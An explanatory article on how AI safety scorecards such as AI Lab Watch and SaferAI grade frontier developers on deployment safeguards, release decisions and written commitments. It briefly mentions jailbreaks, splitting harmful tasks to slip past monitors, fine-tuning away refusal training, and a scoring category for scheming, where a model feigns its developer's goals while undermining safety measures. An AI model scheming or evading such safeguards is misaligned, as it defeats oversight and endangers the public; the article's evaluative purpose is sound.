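# How Safety Scorecards Grade AI Companies on Deployment, Release and Commitments

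## What do safety scorecards measure, and what does it mean to give a company credit?

A safety scorecard is a published assessment that gives AI companies points, percentages or letter grades for what they do to keep their models from causing harm. Nonprofit groups and independent researchers produce these scorecards and have no authority over the companies they grade. Most scorecards deal mainly with developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as the best existing ones, and focus largely on severe dangers such as help with building biological weapons. The stated aim of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is to make safety practices visible and comparable, so that companies' concern for their reputation counters the pressure to put profit first.

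The main schemes are these:

- AI Lab Watch is a website that gives companies percentage scores for a range of safety practices; its maker, Zach Stein-Perlman, in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), announced a version rebuilt from scratch.
- SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades companies' written safety policies in percentages, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, did for twelve companies.
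- The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose panel of outside experts gives companies letter grades from A to F across six areas of safety.
- *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a yearly exercise in which researchers score developers out of 100 for how much they disclose.
- Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared the public record of 16 companies with their promises and gave each a percentage.

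### How a model reaches its users

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a company that wants outside users has to decide whether to give them the weights.

Deployment means putting a model to use anywhere, including inside the company, while release means making it available to people outside. A model may therefore be deployed long before it is released. For example, a company has deployed a model without releasing it if its engineers use it to write code but customers have no access to it.

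Under hosted access, the company runs the model and users send it requests over the internet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several degrees of hosted access. Users could reach Midjourney v7, an image generator, only through a particular application. Anthropic offered Claude 4 through a programming interface (API), which lets outside developers build a model into their own products. OpenAI also let customers fine-tune GPT-5, or train it further for their own purposes, without giving them the weights.

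With open weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model. Meta released Llama 4 this way, as did the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, though people often call their models open source. Users gain a good deal from open weights because they can adapt a model to a neglected language, study its flaws, or run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone.

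A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. If a hosted model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the company can fix it for every user at once or switch the model off, but it cannot recall copies of published weights. The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, says in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that the original developer is effectively unable to decommission systems that others have built on its weights.

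A company can also use a staged release, in which it starts with a small group of users or a weaker version of the model and widens access as it deals with problems. This works best while the company still hosts the model, because it can then narrow access again.

### Deployment safeguards

A deployment safeguard limits the harm a model can do in use. Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot how to make a pathogen more contagious. Several safeguards could stop the answer:

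- Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer trains it on harmful requests, including disguised ones, until it declines them.
- An input filter is a separate program that checks the question and blocks it before it reaches the model. An output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user.
- Monitoring covers many conversations at once, so that staff can close the account of someone who keeps asking about pathogens in different words.
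- Identity checks come before any question. A company might open its advanced biology features only to customers who prove that they work at a recognised laboratory.

None of these safeguards is dependable alone. Bengio and colleagues describe a project that collected more than 60,000 attacks that made leading models violate their companies' rules. Users can also split a dangerous task into steps that look innocent individually, which makes the misuse hard for monitors to detect. The usual remedy is defence in depth, in which a company combines refusal training with filters and monitoring so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Layering makes scoring harder, since a list of safeguards does not show how well they work together.

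Releasing a model's weights removes most layers of protection. Filters, monitoring and identity checks run on the company's servers, so anyone with a downloaded copy can run it without them. Refusal training stays in the weights, but users can undo it by fine-tuning. Some developers therefore remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues consider this promising, but say nobody can yet reliably measure how well such protections hold up against a determined attacker.

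### Safety frameworks and public promises

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. Under most frameworks, if a model crosses a capability threshold, certain safeguards must be in place before the company goes further. For instance, OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold for a model that can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

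METR, a research nonprofit that introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, counted twelve companies with a published policy in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). All twelve policies included deployment safeguards, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors do.

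Scorers also hold companies to voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law required when the companies made them. The White House published the first major set, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in July 2023. Seven companies signed it at once, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The document contains eight commitments. The companies agreed to red-team new models before every major public release within the document's scope, which means having their own staff and independent experts attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The testers are to pay particular attention to weapons development, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and societal harms such as bias. The companies also agreed to publish a report for each significant new model, including its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests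 of whether it is fit to deploy.

The commitments have two large gaps. The preamble describes a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public, yet none of the eight commitments requires a company to hold back a model that tests badly. And the promise to protect model weights covers only unreleased ones, so a company can publish weights without breaking it. The July text also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which left out new models from a company trailing the leaders. Wang and colleagues note that for the September signatories, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best.

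The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, go further on release. Sixteen organisations signed at first and four joined later. They agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If no mitigation can do so, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, archived by AGORA).

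That is a real stopping rule, but each company sets its own threshold, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below it. With a lax enough threshold, the clause would never require a company to stop. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had done so at the time of writing and six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

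California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

### The parts of a scoring scheme

A scoring scheme has four parts: criteria, an evidence rule, a scale and a method for combining scores. The study of the White House commitments is a convenient example because its scale is simple.

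Criteria are the practices or documents that scorers look for. Wang and colleagues call theirs indicators, and they took all 30 word for word from the White House text. Some of that text is too vague to score. For example, one indicator concerns whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. The researchers decided that a company meets it if it explicitly identifies such a team and documents that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

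Scorecards differ in what evidence they accept. Wang and colleagues accepted only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. SaferAI's researchers read only the companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute uses public documents, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a survey. When scorers rely only on published material, a company that runs excellent checks in private gets the same zero as one that runs none.

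A scorecard's scale determines how much credit a company can get for its evidence. In their White House study, Wang and colleagues scored each indicator 1 or 0. SaferAI's scale has seven steps from 0 to 100%, so a company can get partial credit for a measure that is incomplete, narrow, conditional or only planned. Even a yes-or-no scale requires judgement. Two of the White House study's researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

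Aggregation turns the separate scores into one. The common method is a weighted average:

S = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here c is the credit a company earns on a criterion, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight of that criterion. For example, a scheme might have two criteria, output filters with a weight of 3 and identity checks with a weight of 1. A company with filters on only some of its products and complete identity checks earns 0.5 for the filters and 1 for the checks. Its score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / (3 + 1) = 2.5 / 4, or 62.5%. If the weights were swapped, the same safeguards would score 3.5 / 4, or 87.5%.

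An average also lets strength on one criterion make up for a gap on another. With the original weights, a company with perfect identity checks and no filters would still score 25%, even though it would have no filter to stop a malicious customer with genuine identity documents.

A scorecard without explicit weights still gives more weight to commitments with more indicators. Wang and colleagues counted every indicator once, but they drew seven from the commitment on public reporting and three from the one on protecting model weights, so public reporting makes up 23% of the total and protecting model weights 10%. The promise to use AI for "society's greatest challenges", such as climate change, also has three indicators, so it counts as much as red-teaming.

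### Promise, practice and outcome

A company can earn credit for a promise, a practice or an outcome. For identity checks, the promise is a commitment in the company's safety framework to verify customers before they can use a dangerous capability. The practice is staff or software verifying them. The outcome is that people who want to cause harm do not get the help they want.

A scorer can confirm a promise by reading it, but confirming a practice requires disclosure by the company or an audit. A company's practices may not match its promises, so credit for promises alone can make it look better than it is. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. A company with strong internal practices but little documentation will look worse than it is.

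A company can also follow a good practice without achieving a good outcome. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, while noting that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Similarly, a company can define capability thresholds clearly and test against them faithfully, but still have set them too high to catch a dangerous model before deployment.

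SaferAI's ratings of frameworks mainly grade promises. The White House study grades companies' disclosed practices against their promises. The AI Safety Index covers both promises and practices, and adds benchmark results. These come closest to measuring outcomes, but they show how a model behaves in a test rather than what users later do with it.

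## How did AI Lab Watch turn deployment practices into points?

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024, essentially as a one-person project, with no funding or organisation behind him. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he said he had collected actions companies could take to make AI safer, then evaluated some leading companies against them. He rebuilt the scorecard in May 2025 and stopped maintaining it that September.

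The 2024 version of AI Lab Watch had a separate category for deployment, which covered both how a company released its models and the safeguards around them. In 2025 Stein-Perlman narrowed the category to preventing catastrophic misuse of hosted models.

### The 2024 version

The original categories included deployment, risk assessment, training, security, internal governance, alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and scalable alignment (methods that would still work on systems too capable for people to check directly). The launch post and the discussions of it don't include the category weights or the points for each deployment criterion, and the 2025 version has replaced the original on the site. But the discussions show what several of the criteria were and what Stein-Perlman accepted as evidence.

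To meet the first deployment criterion, a company had to keep its most powerful models private or offer them through an API or something similar. A company that published weights could still qualify if it named a specific risk-assessment result that would make it stop. Stein-Perlman asked in *Questions for labs* (2024), which he published alongside the scorecard, whether any threshold of risk or capability would lead Meta to stop releasing weights. Naming a threshold would not have helped Meta with the rest of the category, where some criteria required safeguards that no developer can impose on downloaded copies. Readers objected that this penalised open weights.

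**Identity checks and enforcement.** Companies earned points for checking customers' identities and for enforcing their rules against users who broke them. The measures had to be in place already, although Stein-Perlman agreed that a credible plan to introduce identity checks at a reasonable threshold should also count. He asked several companies whether they required serious identity checks for any type of access. He also asked what they did, both in training and while the model was running, to make their models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. He was unsure whether system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model, could prevent misuse at all, and thought he might leave them out.

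Another criterion gave credit for letting third parties test models for dangerous capabilities. One reader pointed to a press report that only Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to a model before release. Stein-Perlman warned against giving the company too much credit, because the institute had apparently received only a version with safety training and filters in place. Testers with such access can learn how well the safeguards work, but much less about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

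A company could also earn points by committing to assess risks before deployment. One reader complained that the scorecard gave too many points for promises, but Stein-Perlman did not credit every promise. Another reader wanted OpenAI to get credit for pledging 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Stein-Perlman replied that the pledge covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, which might be very little by 2027 because companies' use of computing power was growing exponentially. He later collected companies' promises on a separate page, which he described in *AI companies' commitments* (2024) as "not connected to the scorecard".

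Stein-Perlman gave staged release a low priority. In *Staged release* (2024), published ten days before the launch, he pointed out that the term had become vaguer since 2019, when OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 over nine months, starting with weaker versions. He argued that few new models went far beyond existing ones, so there was little need to introduce them gradually. A company that tested its models well, left a safety margin, guarded against jailbreaks and monitored use would gain almost nothing from staging. But he didn't think any company was doing all of this very well, so he still saw some value in staging as a backstop. He tentatively asked companies to release frontier models at first without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks), or to offer these only to trusted users or to few enough people to watch closely.

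### Scoring from public information

Stein-Perlman could only score what he could find out, so any company's score depended at least partly on how much it had explained and whether anyone there corrected his mistakes. A week before publishing his questions, he sent them to several companies, though he failed to reach Microsoft, and got almost nothing back. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, then sent corrections that included two facts not previously public. Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48 in response and said he had not yet worked through all of the feedback.

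This was a bigger problem for security. Several readers thought that Google, given its long experience, protected its systems better than OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the scorecard had the order wrong. Stein-Perlman shared their impression of Google, but said it was hard to capture the quality of a company's security with objective criteria based on public information, and asked for suggestions. One reader mentioned that Google's staff logged in with physical security keys, which some other companies did not reliably use, but nobody produced a full checklist.

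Readers also disputed the weights. In the training category, a company got twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them) as for red-teaming. One critic argued that this research was already likely to raise a company's scores for scalable alignment and for its alignment programme, so the scorecard in effect counted it three times. This is a reasonable objection to any weighted average in which a company that meets one criterion will probably meet related ones, because the practice behind them then counts for more than the weight of any single criterion. Stein-Perlman responded to a request for adjustable weights by publishing a spreadsheet that readers could copy and change.

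### The 2025 rebuild

Stein-Perlman announced the new scorecard on 26 May 2025. Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, designed the site. Readers could click on a company, a category or a single cell to see the evidence and reasoning behind it. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave these scores as of 13 July, in percent:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
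|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
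| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **100** | **27** | **21** | **17** | **5** | **3** | **3** | **1** |

Scheming here means that a model pretends to share its developer's goals while undermining safety measures to gain power. The site paid particular attention to scheming by models that a company uses internally, so the scheming category now covered part of deployment.

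AI Lab Watch placed deployment safeguards for outside users under misuse prevention. The standard was that companies should prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse of models offered through an API, once those models could enable catastrophic harm. The description covered only hosted access, and there was no longer a separate category for how a company releases its models in general.

Misuse prevention made up 12% of the total weight but had much less influence on the results, because every company scored so low on it. Anthropic scored 12% in the category, which added 0.12 × 12, or about 1.4 points, to its total of 27. Risk assessment added 11.9 points and safety research 9.5. If Stein-Perlman had dropped the misuse row and scaled up the other weights, Anthropic would have scored about 30%, Google DeepMind 23% and OpenAI 19%, and their order would have stayed the same.

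But a company that did well on misuse would have stood out. If OpenAI had earned full marks on that row and nothing else had changed, its score would have risen from 17% to 29%, overtaking Anthropic's.

The last version of the site had slightly higher misuse scores. Anthropic scored 14%, OpenAI 9%, Google DeepMind 4% and xAI 1%, while Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored 0%. OpenAI therefore led Google DeepMind on safeguards against misuse, although it had trailed overall in July. The overall ranking would have misled a customer or regulator interested mainly in deployment safeguards.

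### What a score of 14% meant

In the misuse row, Stein-Perlman used public information to judge how ready each company was for models that could enable a catastrophe. A score of 14% therefore did not mean that 86% of dangerous requests got through. A company could block nearly every harmful request today and still score low if it had published little to show that its safeguards would stop a determined attacker from getting catastrophic help from a more capable model.

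Scores were also very low in the other categories largely about future dangers. The best final score was 8% for preventing scheming and 5% for extreme security, compared with 70% for boosting safety research, which companies can do now. Under the especially demanding security standard, companies were to prepare to protect their weights and code even from top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, by the time AI massively speeds up research and development. Hardly any company could be expected to meet that standard in 2025, and readers can infer little from a score near zero about a company's defences against ordinary criminals.

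The low misuse scores already matter for current models. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025), Stein-Perlman wrote that a company can show a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe despite having them. Until about May 2025, the companies had relied on the absence of dangerous capabilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might be able to give extremists substantial help in making biological weapons.

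That made safeguards much more important. A weak filter does little damage unless the model can help with a weapon, in which case the filter may be what prevents an attack. Stein-Perlman wrote that these companies now had to stop extremists from misusing their models through the API and from obtaining the weights. The misuse row was directly relevant to API misuse, but the security row was less useful for judging whether extremists could steal the weights, because its standard involved far more capable attackers.

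By late summer the four companies could no longer rule out the condition attached to the misuse standard, and the highest score on that row was 14%. This is some reason for concern, but how much depends on whether the criteria covered the safeguards that matter and on how much the companies were doing in private, neither of which can be determined from the score.

### The dispute over the percentages

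Stein-Perlman explained on the site that he weighted criteria and categories by their current importance for safety and by how much a company's result on them reveals about its safety. An important practice could therefore get a low weight if public evidence about it was poor. He called the weights and the scores on particular criteria largely judgement calls, and wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". He also said that the list was not exhaustive and that some important variables were hard to measure.

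When Stein-Perlman announced the rebuild, Hatfield-Dodds asked why the site had so many numbers, and presented them more prominently than the information, if its author didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He thought they conveyed a lot of real information that a more cautious presentation would lose, and he knew of no good way to make them less prominent while keeping their value.

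A LessWrong user named habryka, who had worked on the site's design, defended the numerical scores as a guide to the content. habryka argued that readers would otherwise face a huge amount of prose, and that they could use the scores to find the parts to look at, usually where companies differed most or where scores were unusually high or low.

Another reader, Anders Lindström, called it silly to give scores based on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, but nobody in the thread answered.

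In July, OpenAI had a score of 37% on AI Lab Watch for boosting safety research. Stein-Perlman judged that it had earned a little over a third of the credit available for doing and publishing research on extreme risks and for helping outside researchers with model access and mentoring. A score of 100% would mean that OpenAI had done everything on the list, but not that its models were safe, since the list was incomplete and its items might not be enough. Two companies with the same score could need different improvements, because the score does not show which parts of the work were missing.

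The numbers are easiest to defend as comparisons between companies in the same row. Anthropic scored 14% for misuse prevention and Google DeepMind scored 4%, which means Stein-Perlman found considerably more evidence of preparation at Anthropic. A reader could click through to check whether the evidence supported that. This is close to habryka's defence, and it seems right.

Overall scores are harder to defend, because they also depend on how one person weighted research against security or planning. They also can't be compared between versions. Anthropic's score fell from a corrected 48 in 2024 to 27 in July 2025, but Stein-Perlman had rewritten the criteria in between, so the drop isn't evidence that Anthropic became less careful. A reader pointed out at the launch that a company can rank first and still pose a risk that reasonable people would find unacceptable.

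### The end of the site and its influence

Starting in September 2025, a notice on the home page said that Stein-Perlman was no longer maintaining the site but might return to it or hand it to someone else. He has since started researching donation opportunities.

His original goal for the scorecard involved getting attention, but weeks before the 2024 launch he realised he was not on track to get it. He published largely to get feedback on whether to continue. In the launch discussion, he said a scorecard designed for public attention would need criteria that were better justified, more widely agreeable and less focused on existential risk. A credible organisation would need to produce or at least endorse it, and recognised experts would need to do the scoring, ideally by a set process. He expected someone else to produce such a scorecard soon, though some readers urged him to find an institution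 to host his own project instead of waiting.

The Future of Life Institute published something very like this in December 2024, when seven AI and governance experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, graded six companies. The institute didn't necessarily take the design from Stein-Perlman, since expert panels are a common way to grade organisations.

There is little sign that other schemes borrowed AI Lab Watch's criteria or weights. Stelling and colleagues list it among earlier assessments with scores, and describe their own work as narrower and more detailed. They say most existing assessments are not explicitly connected to mature risk management in other industries, and they based their own criteria on practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Wang and colleagues say the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index inspired their method.

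## How are the deployment safeguards in written safety frameworks scored?

AI Lab Watch judged misuse safeguards on any public evidence Stein-Perlman could find, whereas SaferAI scores only what a company's safety framework commits it to do. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and, for each of the 780 scores, published supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

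SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered everything a company had published, including model cards and research papers. The group later narrowed the scope to written safety frameworks for three reasons. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a paper may describe something a company did once. Large companies publish far more than small ones, which could tilt the scores in their favour. And model cards vary in detail, even between models from the same developer. Under the narrower scope, Anthropic got no credit for red-teaming models for dangers nobody had listed beforehand, which it described in 2022, because its framework doesn't include the practice.

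Scoring only the written framework makes the comparison fairer but leaves out much of the evidence on deployment. If a company describes its filters thoroughly in a model card but vaguely in its framework, SaferAI scores the vague description. Stelling and colleagues reply that their criteria cover practices companies ought to document publicly. They take a low score to mean that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

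### From 65 criteria to one percentage

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth 25% of the total:

- Risk identification (9 criteria) covers which dangers a company looks for and how it expects them to lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation (15 criteria) covers how much risk the company will accept and which thresholds trigger which protections.
- Risk treatment (21 criteria) covers the protections themselves and how the company monitors them.
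- Risk governance (20 criteria) covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks that the company follows its own rules.

The researchers score every criterion on the same scale:

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some evidence of thought, but sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
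| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
| 100% | An exemplary treatment of every aspect |

The steps between scores are smaller at the two ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues thought distinguishing a passing mention from no mention required more precision than separating two middling answers. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider" because nobody outside a company can hold it to something it only said it might do.

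One researcher first scored three of the dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The methods section doesn't include an agreement rate to compare with the 76% in the White House study, so it is hard to know how often a different team would have chosen 25% where this one chose 50%.

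The researchers group related criteria, then combine those groups into larger ones within each dimension. At each level they take a weighted average, with weights that reflect their own view of what matters most. A criterion's share of the total is its own weight multiplied by the weights at every level above it.

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, regardless of how many criteria it has, so some single criteria carry a lot of weight. One such criterion is whether a framework covers the main risks in the research literature. It makes up half of a group that is worth 40% of risk identification, so its share is 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 5% of the total. A company can therefore gain more by covering those risks than by perfectly describing its deployment safeguards, which are worth 4.4% as a group.

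### What a company has to write

The risk treatment dimension is split equally between protections and monitoring. Within protections, security against theft of the weights and deployment measures count for 35% each. The remaining 30% goes to assurance processes, which are ways of showing that a model won't cause harm on its own initiative even if it has dangerous capabilities. Since risk treatment is 25% of the overall score, deployment measures make up 4.4% of it (0.25 × 0.50 × 0.35).

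SaferAI expects frameworks to pair each capability threshold with a safeguard threshold, which sets how well protections must work once a model reaches that capability. For example, a company might decide that once a model can help novices make a biological weapon, its safeguards must keep the success rate of attempted jailbreaks below 1%.

Three criteria then deal with the deployment measures themselves:

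- **Definition.** The company must specify precisely which measures it uses or plans to use for every safeguard threshold.
- **Proof.** It must show in advance that these measures will meet the threshold, and settle beforehand what would count as sufficient evidence. Stelling and colleagues give the example of experiments showing that a certain amount of refusal training makes a model resist 99.9% of jailbreaks. A process for gathering such evidence later earns partial credit.
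- **Outside verification.** The company must have a structured external process, such as outside red-teaming of its safeguards. It must explain how it chooses the experts and guarantees their independence, and make their reports available with sensitive details removed.

The deployment score D combines them as follows, where d is the score for definition, p for proof and v for outside verification:

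D = the larger of (0.6d + 0.4p) and v

Outside verification thus replaces the other two criteria when it scores higher than their average. A company with 25% for both definition and proof would score 90% if it committed to an excellent external process. This is sensible, since an outsider's attempt to break a filter reveals more about it than the company's own description does. But the scorers see only the written commitment. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company could do well on their auditing criterion and still hire auditors without enough expertise or independence, and the same is true of outside verification here.

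To score highly without outside verification, a company would need to be much more specific than any has been so far. It might write that once a model can help novices make a known pathogen, it will run particular input and output filters on every conversation and limit advanced biology features to verified laboratories. It would report how often attackers with a given amount of time and skill got past these measures in tests, and state the failure rate it would accept. It would do the same for every higher threshold.

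Among the other criteria related to deployment, safeguard thresholds for deployment are worth 1.7% of the total, and monitoring whether protections keep working is worth 5%, though that 5% also covers security and assurance. A policy of halting development or deployment when safeguards fall short is worth 3.3%, and a clear procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model is worth 1.6%. None of the 65 criteria adds or deducts points for publishing a model's weights.

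### How Anthropic's framework scored 40% on deployment

Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. It sorted protections into standards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make weapons capable of causing mass casualties.

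Anthropic scored 50% for definition. Its ASL-2 section listed specific measures, including usage policies, training against harmful answers, automated detection, protections on fine-tuning and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. For ASL-3, it mostly described what the measures had to achieve. Anthropic would have to map the ways an adversary could misuse a model, build several layers of defence, test them by red-teaming, fix problems quickly and monitor use, but it didn't specify which filters or checks it would use. The scorers wanted the ASL-3 measures spelled out and called this "especially necessary given they currently have models deployed under ASL-3".

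Anthropic described layered defences as an area of active research and left room to add new techniques, and a framework that named one type of filter might soon be out of date. That would be a good reason to leave the safeguards for a distant threshold unspecified, but it is a weaker one at ASL-3, because Anthropic already knew which safeguards it was running and could have listed them with a promise to update the list.

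Anthropic scored 25% on proof that its deployment measures would work. Its framework required red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get help with causing a catastrophe. That process would produce evidence, but only once a model needed ASL-3 protection, and the company would judge the result itself. The framework gave no advance evidence that the measures would pass. Anthropic scored 10% on outside verification because it promised to seek input from external experts but didn't make clear that this covered deployment measures.

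The scores combine like this:

- Deployment measures: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40%. The 10% for outside verification is lower, so it has no effect.
- All protections: 0.35 × 40 for security + 0.35 × 40 for deployment + 0.30 × 14 for assurance = 32%.
- Risk treatment: 0.5 × 32 for protections + 0.5 × 51 for monitoring = 41.5%, which appears as 41% in the results.
- Overall: (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34%.

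Deployment measures supplied 1.75 of those 34 points. With a perfect deployment score and nothing else changed, Anthropic would have reached about 37%.

The scorers also counted some passages more than once. The red-teaming requirement helped Anthropic earn 50% for stating a safeguard threshold in words, and it was also the evidence for the 25% on proof. A remark about catching a high share of misuse attempts counted towards both the definition of the measures and a numerical safeguard threshold, for which Anthropic earned 10%. How clearly a company writes one paragraph can therefore affect its score in more than one place.

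### How the twelve companies did

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues gave these scores, in percent:

| Company | Definition | Proof | Outside verification | Deployment measures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50 | 25 | 10 | 40 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 50 | 25 | 25 | 40 | 33 |
| G42 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 30 | 24 |
| Meta | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 21 |
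| Google DeepMind | 50 | 25 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 18 |
| Amazon | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 18 |
| xAI | 25 | 10 | 0 | 19 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 25 | 10 | 0 | 19 | 16 |
| Magic | 25 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 11 |
| Naver | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cohere | 25 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 8 |

The best and worst deployment scores differ by 30 percentage points, but that gap accounts for only 1.3 points of the overall score. Google DeepMind shared the top deployment score but came fifth overall, largely because it earned 11% for governance. The deployment scores measure only how well each company documented its safeguards.

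Small differences in the last column mean little, because the appendix's figures differ from the main results by up to 1 point on overall scores and 4 on a dimension. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is within these discrepancies. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write. Stelling and colleagues disclose this repeatedly. SaferAI's help did not necessarily bias the scoring, but it gave G42 an obvious advantage in knowing what SaferAI looks for.

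The companies lost points on deployment for not specifying which safeguards must be running when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI described "potential safeguards" in some detail without committing to them, and Google DeepMind listed measures that its response "may include". G42 defined measures for its first three capability levels but not for the fourth. Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Cohere mentioned measures such as refusing harmful requests or monitoring outputs, but did not tie them to particular capability levels.

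Amazon devoted nearly three pages to security, naming its encryption standards and describing mathematical methods for checking that critical components work correctly. It scored 74% on protecting its model weights but 25% on deployment measures. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can borrow established protocols from cybersecurity, while AI deployment safety has no equivalent source.

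No company scored above 10% for setting numerical thresholds for its deployment safeguards. OpenAI scored highest on thresholds described in words, with 75%, because its framework separates resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use and limiting access to trusted users. But it gave no figure for how often a jailbreak could succeed.

The most common gaps were outside deployment. Eight frameworks scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other four scored 10% or less. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The median score for assurance processes was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, and most frameworks had no risk management executive separate from the decision-makers.

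Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it copied the best answer any of the twelve had given on each criterion. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting what others have already published. This is less true of deployment, where the corresponding figure is 40%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reached it, so they would have to write something new to score higher.

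Scores can also fall when a company revises its framework. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but in its August version it said only that it might give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications, so its score for outside verification of deployment measures fell. Google DeepMind also lost points. It had said it would update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, through red-teaming and revised threat models, but later said it might do so if monitoring after release made this necessary.

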